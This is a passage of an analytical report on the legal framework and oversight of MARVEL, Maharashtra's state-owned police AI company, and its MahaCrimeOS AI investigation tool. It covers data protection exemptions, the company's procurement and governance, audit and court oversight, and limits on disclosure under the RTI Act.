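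The exemption for offences is also loosely worded. It requires only that the processing be "in the interest of" the investigation, while the exemptions for legal claims and for courts require that it be "necessary". The police must still show proportionality under the constitutional test, but because of the looser wording, anyone who wants to argue about proportionality will probably have to go to a High Court instead of the data protection regulator.

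Section 17(2)(a) goes further by letting the central government exempt a state body from the whole Act, including the security duty, on grounds such as national security and public order. The law firm ELP's *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026) objects to the breadth of this power and asks for clear principles and reasons in place of "unfettered executive discretion". Maharashtra could not grant MARVEL such an exemption itself, and there is no public sign that the central government has. Ordinary bank fraud would not easily fit the listed grounds.

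Section 17(2)(b) exempts processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics. The exemption applies only if nobody uses the data for a decision about a specific person and the work follows prescribed standards. DPDP Wiki's *Section 17. Exemptions* links these to Rule 16 of the 2025 Rules, which the central government made under the Act.

SFLC.in also criticises the Act because, unlike the European Union's data protection regulation, it gives people no right to object to an automated decision or ask for human review. Adding the right might change little for MARVEL. The European right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, and Maharashtra's officials say an officer always decides. Section 17(1)(c) would also have removed the right for investigations if Parliament had put it among the Act's other individual rights.

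Poddar and the critics largely agree on what the law is. Poddar concedes that India has no specific AI law, and told Indian Masterminds that the data protection Act exempts government use while still providing guidelines. SFLC.in calls the same exemptions a "massive carve out for law enforcement" and concentrates on those for national security and public order. Section 17(1)(c) matters more for MahaCrimeOS AI, because it covers any offence and needs no order from the central government.

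### What is in force in December 2026

The police are not exempt from the Act, because section 17 is not yet in force, but neither are the duties from which it will exempt them. The Government of India's *G.S.R. 843(E)* (2025) brings the Act into force in three stages, and the Rules follow the same pattern.

| Start | Parts of the Act | 2025 Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, creation of the Data Protection Board, rule-making powers, amendment of the RTI Act | 1, 2 and 17–21 |
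| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, and the Board's power to investigate breaches of registration conditions | 4 |
| 13 May 2027 | Main duties, individual rights, all the section 17 exemptions, complaints and penalties | 3, 5–16, 22 and 23 |

The Delhi government's *Phased Implementation under Rule 1(2) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules* gives dates for the Rules that are a day later. The November 2026 stage, which concerns consent managers, has little to do with policing because the police will not need people's permission to use their data. *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) explains that consent managers are companies through which people can give and withdraw that permission.

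The Data Protection Board, the regulator meant to hear complaints and impose penalties, exists in law but has no members. The central government invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026. An official said the government had not finalised the appointments as of 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Constitutional challenges to the data protection framework are pending before the Supreme Court, according to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva.

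No AI law fills the gap. The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are not binding. Global Voices' *India’s race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) notes that the current framework does not require anyone to disclose how an AI system works or to assess its impact before using it. A 2025 bill would require ethical reviews and bias audits and restrict some uses of AI in surveillance, but Parliament had not passed it by April 2026.

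### How MARVEL can obtain government data

The most specific rules for MARVEL are in a procedure annexed to a Home Department resolution of 6 August 2024, the Government of Maharashtra's *मार्वल या शासकीय कंपनीस संशोधन व दक्षता प्रयोजनासाठी “Data Sharing* (2024). The procedure covers MARVEL's requests for data from departments and departments' requests for MARVEL to analyse their data.

MARVEL may ask any state department for data for research and development "aimed at enhancing law enforcement and security capabilities". Its chief executive sends the request to the Home Department, stating the purpose, the kind and amount of data, the intended use and the date by which MARVEL needs it. The Home Department reviews the request and seeks approval from the department that holds the data. Sensitive data "may" need higher-level approval. Approvals "shall be granted as soon as possible but not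 later than 15 days". Read literally, that sentence does not allow refusal. Officials presumably can refuse, but the procedure lists no grounds for them to cite.

The department must anonymise or de-identify personal information "to the extent possible" before handing it over. How much protection this gives depends on the project. A department can strip names from a table of traffic accidents, but it cannot anonymise a photograph for a face-matching tool without making it useless. Records without names can also identify people, because a list of someone's phone locations usually shows where that person sleeps and works.

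In the other situation, a law enforcement department asks MARVEL to analyse data "for research and vigilance purposes". The Home Department decides on the request based on its relevance to law enforcement and MARVEL's capacity. The criteria do not include privacy, and the anonymisation clause appears only in the rules for MARVEL's own requests.

The procedure covers security in the most detail. Data must move by encrypted storage device or secure transfer, and both sides must use encryption, access controls and regular audits. When MARVEL requests data, a written agreement with the supplying department must restrict onward sharing, but there is no general rule on what these agreements must forbid, and none of them is public. Results of an analysis stay confidential unless the Home Department approves their release to others. The procedure sets no retention period, duty to delete or penalties.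 It requires compliance with data protection law, but in August 2024 none of the DPDP Act was in force.

Of the four requirements in the *Puttaswamy* test, the procedure best meets the one on aim, since each request must state a purpose. On legality, it has the same weakness as any resolution. On proportionality, MARVEL must specify how much data it wants, but nobody has to ask whether less would be enough. The procedure falls furthest behind the phone-tapping rules on the fourth requirement, guarantees against abuse. Those rules require a state review committee to meet at least every two months, exclude the Home Secretary from it, and let it order the destruction of recordings. Under the MARVEL procedure, officials approve requests in advance, but no committee reviews those approvals afterwards or can order the deletion of data.

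The research exemption in the DPDP Act would cover only part of this work. It could apply if MARVEL used old complaints to teach software to read Marathi handwriting, because nobody would be deciding anything about the people who wrote them. Loading arrest photographs into a tool that picks out suspects would fall outside the exemption, because the tool is meant to single out one of the people photographed. The police would then have to rely on the exemption for investigating offences.

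### One victim's records

Nitu Y, the defrauded bank clerk, gave the police bank statements, phone numbers and screenshots. Criminal procedure law and the constitutional test govern what the police do with them. From May 2027 the police would still not have to give someone in her position a data protection notice, though they would have to keep the files secure. There is no public information on whether complainants learn that a language model on a private company's cloud will read their bank statements.

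MahaCrimeOS AI then sends the case to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Lim reports that Microsoft's Defender for Cloud, a security product, protects this part of the system. That is relevant to the security duty but does not settle who can see the data. The contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the data stays in India, who holds the encryption keys, how long Microsoft or CyberEye keeps copies, or whether either may use case files to improve its products. Microsoft may well promise not to use the files this way, as cloud companies often do for business customers. Once section 8(1) is in force, the fiduciary will be responsible for how both companies handle the data, but no public document establishes whether the fiduciary is the police, MARVEL or both.

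In its March 2026 resolution, the Government of Maharashtra recorded its IT department's suggestion to explore hosting the platform in the State Data Centre. Hosting it there would give the state more control over stored files, but Microsoft would still receive the data if the software kept sending each case to a model on Azure.

Next, the officer sends letters to banks and phone companies. Criminal procedure law lets the officer demand records, whether a person or a program drafts the letter. The replies also contain other people's data, and in a case like Nitu's, some account holders along the chain of banks may have had no part in the fraud. Under section 11 of the DPDP Act, people will be able to ask their bank with whom it has shared their data, but the bank will not have to disclose a written request from an authorised body investigating an offence. An innocent account holder may therefore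 never learn that the police have the records.

If the software profiled such an account holder as a person of interest, the Act would give them no right to see or correct the profile. An accused person could contest the evidence if the case reached court, but someone the police looked at and then dropped would not get that chance.

The records may also be shared more widely. Under the March 2026 resolution, CCTNS, the national database linking police stations, "should be seamlessly integrated with the platform through APIs", the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The resolution does not specify whether MahaCrimeOS AI would only read from CCTNS or also write to it. Read access might let an officer in Nagpur Rural learn that a suspect's phone number appears in another case, but write access could also spread a mistake in a machine-made summary to police stations that have never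 seen the original complaint. There is no public confirmation that the connection is working, nor any public list of the fields it would cover or the officers who could search them.

The same resolution sets aside 5 million rupees to compile court cases and related material for developing the platform. Such files can name victims and witnesses. Neither the IT department's four conditions nor the Empowered Committee's eight decisions on the project mention personal data.

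Nobody has said when the police would delete Nitu's file. The DPDP Act will not require them to, because the exemption for investigations removes the duty to erase, and section 17(4) separately removes it for state bodies in general. Police have good reasons to keep evidence until a trial and any appeals are over, but those reasons do not apply to every copy on a supplier's server or to the bank records of people the investigation cleared.

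### The cases in court

The closest legal challenge is in neighbouring Telangana, where the activist S.Q. Masood has brought a public interest case in the High Court over police facial recognition. SFLC.in, which lists the case as pending, links it to TSCOP, a police app launched in 2018 that lets officers on patrol photograph a suspect and compare the picture with CCTNS and state databases.

A ruling there would not bind the Bombay High Court, although its judges could adopt the reasoning. It would be most relevant to MARVEL's face-matching software, and much less relevant to a program that drafts letters to banks. SFLC.in cites no comparable case from Maharashtra.

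## Who oversees MARVEL, and what can the public find out?

For the most part, the officials who commission and use MARVEL's tools also oversee the company. The Home Department and the Empowered Committee control its money and projects, and one of the company's founding partners reviews its tools. The national auditor, the state legislature and the courts could examine MARVEL from outside. Anyone can ask the company for records under the Right to Information Act 2005 (RTI Act), but the Act gives officials several grounds for refusing.

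### A state company with a supplier on its board

In its interview with Poddar, Indian Masterminds describes MARVEL as "entirely owned and operated by the state". Other sources support the claim about ownership. Lokmat Times' *Maharashtra to receive AI support through 'MARVEL' to expeditiously solve crimes* (2024) reports that the state committed to providing all the share capital for the first five years, and the March 2026 resolution calls MARVEL a government company. Neither lists the shareholders, but Indian companies must file that information with a national registry, where anyone can inspect it for a small fee.

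The description of MARVEL as "operated by the state" is harder to defend, because a private supplier helps to govern it. The resolution names three directors: the police superintendent of Nagpur Rural, the director of the Indian Institute of Management Nagpur, and Pinaka Technologies, a Chennai firm whose job at MARVEL is to deliver AI tools for the police. Only an individual can be a company director in India, so the third seat presumably belongs to one of Pinaka's own directors, as Lokmat Times reported. Pinaka has also worked for the Indian Navy, the income tax department and the intelligence department of Andhra Pradesh.

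That is not improper in itself, since a technology company needs directors who understand technology, and the law requires them to disclose conflicts of interest to the board. But none of the three directors is there mainly to ask whether the tools work. The other two are the chief executive, whose officers use the tools, and the head of the institute that reviews them.

Free Press Journal's *Police Force To Lean On AI Resources As Investigation Tool* reports that the cabinet named Pinaka as a partner when it approved MARVEL. The state, the institute and Pinaka signed their agreement on 22 March 2024. Neither newspaper mentions a tender or explains why the state picked Pinaka. The agreement would show how Pinaka earns money and who owns the software it writes.

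Two more companies, CyberEye and Microsoft, are involved in MahaCrimeOS AI. MARVEL adapted CyberEye's existing product under a wider agreement between the state and Microsoft to set up three AI centres. The Nagpur centre is to focus on enforcement, monitoring and vigilance, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Launches 'MARVEL' To Secure Govt Information With Artificial Intelligence*. Outlook Business describes Microsoft's role in MahaCrimeOS AI as limited to cloud computing, access to models and engineering support. Microsoft's own press release also credits its engineers with helping to standardise how officers investigate. None of these accounts explains how MARVEL chose CyberEye or whether it considered other companies.

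State ownership could still protect the public if MARVEL sets strict terms for its suppliers. Outsiders would need to read the contracts to know whether it does.

### What the March 2026 resolution requires

On 14 November 2025 the superintendent of Nagpur Rural, acting as MARVEL's chief executive, asked the state to fund an "AI Powered Investigation platform". The IT department gave technical approval, and the Empowered Committee approved a ₹2 crore pilot on 10 December. The Government of Maharashtra issued the formal order three months later. MARVEL gets ₹1.5 crore of this without competitive bidding ("on nomination basis"), and the Home Department spends the rest on compiling court cases and other material.

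A state can reasonably give a small pilot to its own company without a tender, but then there are no rival bids to compare the price against. The IT department did not check the price either. It accepted an estimate from MARVEL, the company receiving the money, as a reference for the purchase because MARVEL "itself is a technical entity". MARVEL may pass some of the money on to private suppliers.

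The platform in the resolution is probably MahaCrimeOS AI, but no public document confirms this, and the resolution never mentions MahaCrimeOS AI, CyberEye or Microsoft. The company and district match. Part of the money is for "customisation", which suits the adaptation of an existing product. Poddar also says on Microsoft's website that the models MARVEL is building have learned from investigation protocols and "judicial pronouncements", which would explain the budget for court cases. But officers had been using MahaCrimeOS AI since April 2025, while the resolution describes a platform still under development. The state may have been funding a new version, or paying late for the old one.

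If they are, the expansion was publicised as settled before the committee had decided on it. Two days after the committee asked to see the pilot's results first, Lim wrote that the tool "will be extended" to all 1,100 police stations, though Fadnavis had only proposed this. Politicians often announce plans before officials have approved the spending. But the committee's chair is a civil servant under the chief minister, and may find it awkward to report that the chief minister's showcase project has failed.

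Even the number of stations is uncertain. Maharashtra has 1,292 sanctioned police stations, according to an official reply reported in Nagpur Today's *RTI Reveals Maharashtra Has 1,292 Police Stations; Nagpur Region Accounts for 89* (2026). Either officials used a rough or older figure, or what they called "all" stations excludes nearly 200.

Most of the committee's eight decisions concern money and procurement, and they are fairly good on both. The state receives the intellectual property "on non-commercial basis" and can use the platform anywhere in Maharashtra. Hosting must go to tender, and a statewide purchase must follow normal procurement rules without favouring a vendor. These terms could let the state change suppliers without starting again if the intellectual property includes CyberEye's original engine as well as the Maharashtra version, but the wording doesn't make clear whether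 it does.

Competition would matter much more in a statewide purchase. At the pilot's rate of ₹1.5 crore for 23 stations, 1,100 stations would cost about ₹72 crore. The actual cost should be well below that, because the state pays for development only once. It could still exceed the ₹21 crore of share capital promised to MARVEL over five years.

Two of the committee's decisions relate more closely to the tool's quality. Experts chosen by the Home Department are to help make it useful to officers in the field, and the committee must see the pilot's "outcomes". These could include error rates, or just be a count of cases opened and letters drafted. Neither the committee's decisions nor the IT department's four conditions mention accuracy, bias or the rights of suspects and complainants.

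The arrangement also gives several roles to one officer, the superintendent of Nagpur Rural, who runs MARVEL, asked for the money, receives it from the state police chief and commands the force that uses the tool. The resolution does not specify who will present the results to the committee. If the superintendent does, the committee will be relying on the person with the most to lose from a bad result.

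### Checks inside the government

MARVEL began under the direct control of the Home Department, which funds it and decides on its requests for data. The department is also responsible for the police, so it would share the embarrassment if the tools failed.

Since 2025 the Empowered Committee has been able to refuse a project, attach conditions or delay an expansion, which makes it the strongest check in regular use. According to ThePrint, its members are the Chief Secretary and the secretaries of departments. Many of those departments are also MARVEL's customers. Senior civil servants are more likely to notice a bad contract than a face-matching tool that works poorly on some groups.

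Poddar relies on academics at the Indian Institute of Management Nagpur to review the tools' ethics in advance, and he says they also oversee the tools' design. Reviewers who work closely with the developers can get a fault fixed before any officer sees the tool, and the institute is a national body that does not answer to the state government. But the institute is partly reviewing its own work, because it has a seat on the board and, according to Fartode, was a partner in building MahaCrimeOS AI. Lokmat Times described the institute's role in 2024 as research and training and did not mention ethical review. Poddar does not name the reviewers or explain what they test for, and it is unclear whether they can stop a tool.

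The Beed police found more independent examiners for DeepEye AI, which is not a MARVEL product, but Gajbhiye reports that a senior officer from the police's own IT department guided the evaluation. According to a Marathi report by Pudhari News (2026), the panel was to submit its report to senior officials. Pudhari also reports that DeepEye is meant to identify cases that qualify for preventive action under a state law that allows detention without trial. Such a tool needs a stricter and more public test than one that drafts letters to banks.

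### Checks from outside

The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's national auditor, oversees audits of state-owned companies. Its *Cluster wise list of PSUs*, which covers 96 public sector bodies in Maharashtra, puts MARVEL under "Law and Order", next to the company responsible for police housing. The CAG appoints the accountants who audit such companies each year and can add its own comments. It can also examine whether a project was worth the money.

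Auditors have taken an interest in police software before. SFLC.in's description of CMAPS, the Delhi crime-mapping system, cites a 2020 document on the CAG's website that records a reply from the Delhi police. A similar exercise in Nagpur Rural could check the claims about time saved. MARVEL's place on the list does not show that the CAG has done such a check, and an ordinary audit of accounts would not test the software.

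The state government must put a government company's annual report and audit before the legislature. Maharashtra's legislators can question ministers about MARVEL, and their committee on public undertakings can summon its officials. A Pulitzer Center reporting project says police AI has spread in India with "no parliamentary oversight and no public scrutiny", though its cases come from Delhi and Uttar Pradesh. Poddar and Microsoft cite no favourable audit or legislative inquiry, though they would have good reason to mention one.

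People can complain about an officer to the state's police complaints authority, which the Supreme Court's judgment in *Prakash Singh* (2006) ordered every state to create. The authority can look into unlawful detention and other abuses of power, so someone arrested because of a bad face match could complain to it. But it investigates officers' conduct, so it might never examine the software that produced the match.

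The High Court has the strongest oversight powers. It can strike down unlawful government action and order officials to produce records, and it would very likely hold that MARVEL is bound by fundamental rights because the state owns and controls it so fully. But litigation is slow, as the phone-tapping case showed, and people cannot challenge software they do not know about.

### What the RTI Act opens up

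The RTI Act covers any body that a government owns, controls or substantially finances, and by the state's own account, MARVEL is such a body. Applicants do not have to give a reason, and officials normally have 30 days to reply. Applicants who are refused can appeal to a more senior official and then to the State Information Commission, which can order disclosure and fine officials. The commission has had a backlog of tens of thousands of cases in recent years, so a determined official can delay disclosure for a long time.

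The Act covers records that MARVEL holds or controls. If CyberEye tested the software and kept the results, MARVEL might truthfully reply that it has no such records. The March 2026 resolution could help applicants, because it entitles the state to "all knowledge resource" along with the intellectual property.

Three exemptions are especially relevant:

- **Commercial confidence.** Section 8(1)(d) protects trade secrets and similar information if disclosure would harm a company's competitive position, unless a larger public interest warrants it.
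- **Investigations.** Section 8(1)(h) protects information that would impede an investigation or prosecution. The Delhi High Court held in *Bhagat Singh* (2007) that officials must show how disclosure would do so, and cannot simply point to an open case.
- **Security bodies.** Section 24 lets a state remove its intelligence and security organisations from the Act, except for allegations of corruption or human rights violations. The March 2026 resolution does not mention any such step for MARVEL, and it would be an odd one for a company that also looks for malnourished children.

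How defensible a refusal would be depends on the record requested. The assessments below are based on the wording of the Act, and an information commission could disagree with them.

| Record requested | Likely objection | Strength of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| CyberEye's source code | Commercial confidence | Strong |
| Total paid to each supplier | Commercial confidence | Weak, because it is public money |
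| Error rates from the pilot | Commercial confidence or investigations | Weak, because totals reveal no individual case |
| File of an open case | Investigations | Often strong |
| Names of the academics who reviewed a tool | Personal information | Stronger since November 2025 |

The DPDP Act changed the rule in the last row. Section 8(1)(j) of the RTI Act used to exempt personal information from disclosure only if it had no relationship to any public activity or interest, or if disclosure would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. Even then, officials could release it in the larger public interest. Since 13 November 2025, the exemption has covered all "information which relates to personal information", with no such limits.

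The central government replies that section 8(2) still allows officials to release exempt information when the public interest outweighs the harm. That is correct, but the change leaves the applicant in a weaker position. An official could once be expected to explain why a reviewer's name was private, but the name is now exempt from the start and the applicant has to persuade the official that the public interest is great enough. The change should not affect requests for error rates or payments to companies, so commercial confidence is probably the bigger obstacle to learning how MARVEL's tools perform.

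SFLC.in reports that officials have frequently refused requests for information about predictive policing systems in India, citing commercial confidence or blanket exemptions. It says the public therefore cannot see the systems' design, training data, accuracy benchmarks, supplier contracts or operating procedures. SFLC.in does not count the refusals, name the bodies responsible or discuss MARVEL, so its account is only a warning about what applicants might face in Maharashtra. Officials there did disclose the number of police stations, but releasing that figure does not harm a supplier or an investigation.

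### The reforms critics want, and the case for internal review

SFLC.in wants police to publish the missing information about how their systems work and how accurate they are, and to let independent auditors check it. Publication should have limits, since training data made from real complaints could expose victims, and a detailed account of how software spots suspicious transfers could help fraudsters avoid detection. Publishing error rates and contract values is much less risky, and the Empowered Committee could do so for the Nagpur Rural pilot without waiting for a new law.

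Other reforms, such as the bias audits in the 2025 AI bill, would need legislation. SFLC.in also points to the European Union's AI Act, which bans police from using real-time biometrics to identify people in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and threats to life. A similar rule in India would restrict MARVEL's real-time face matching. Police could still use it to look for a missing child, but not to scan a crowd for a pickpocket. The rule would hardly affect MahaCrimeOS AI's letters to banks.

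Officials have said little directly against outside review, so their case for internal review has to be inferred from how they describe it. Poddar's concern for sensitive data is a reason to let as few people as possible see case files, but a poor reason to withhold an error rate. He also expects officers' feedback to keep improving the tools after release, a process he calls "alignment". That could work well if officers notice the mistakes and MARVEL records them.

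Fadnavis claims more broadly that technology itself will make the police more transparent and accountable. At the November 2026 launch in Mumbai, he described a digital workflow that relies on hash values, according to Prokerala. A hash value is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. It would help a court detect tampering with a crime scene video, but it would not show whether the software had matched the right face in that video.
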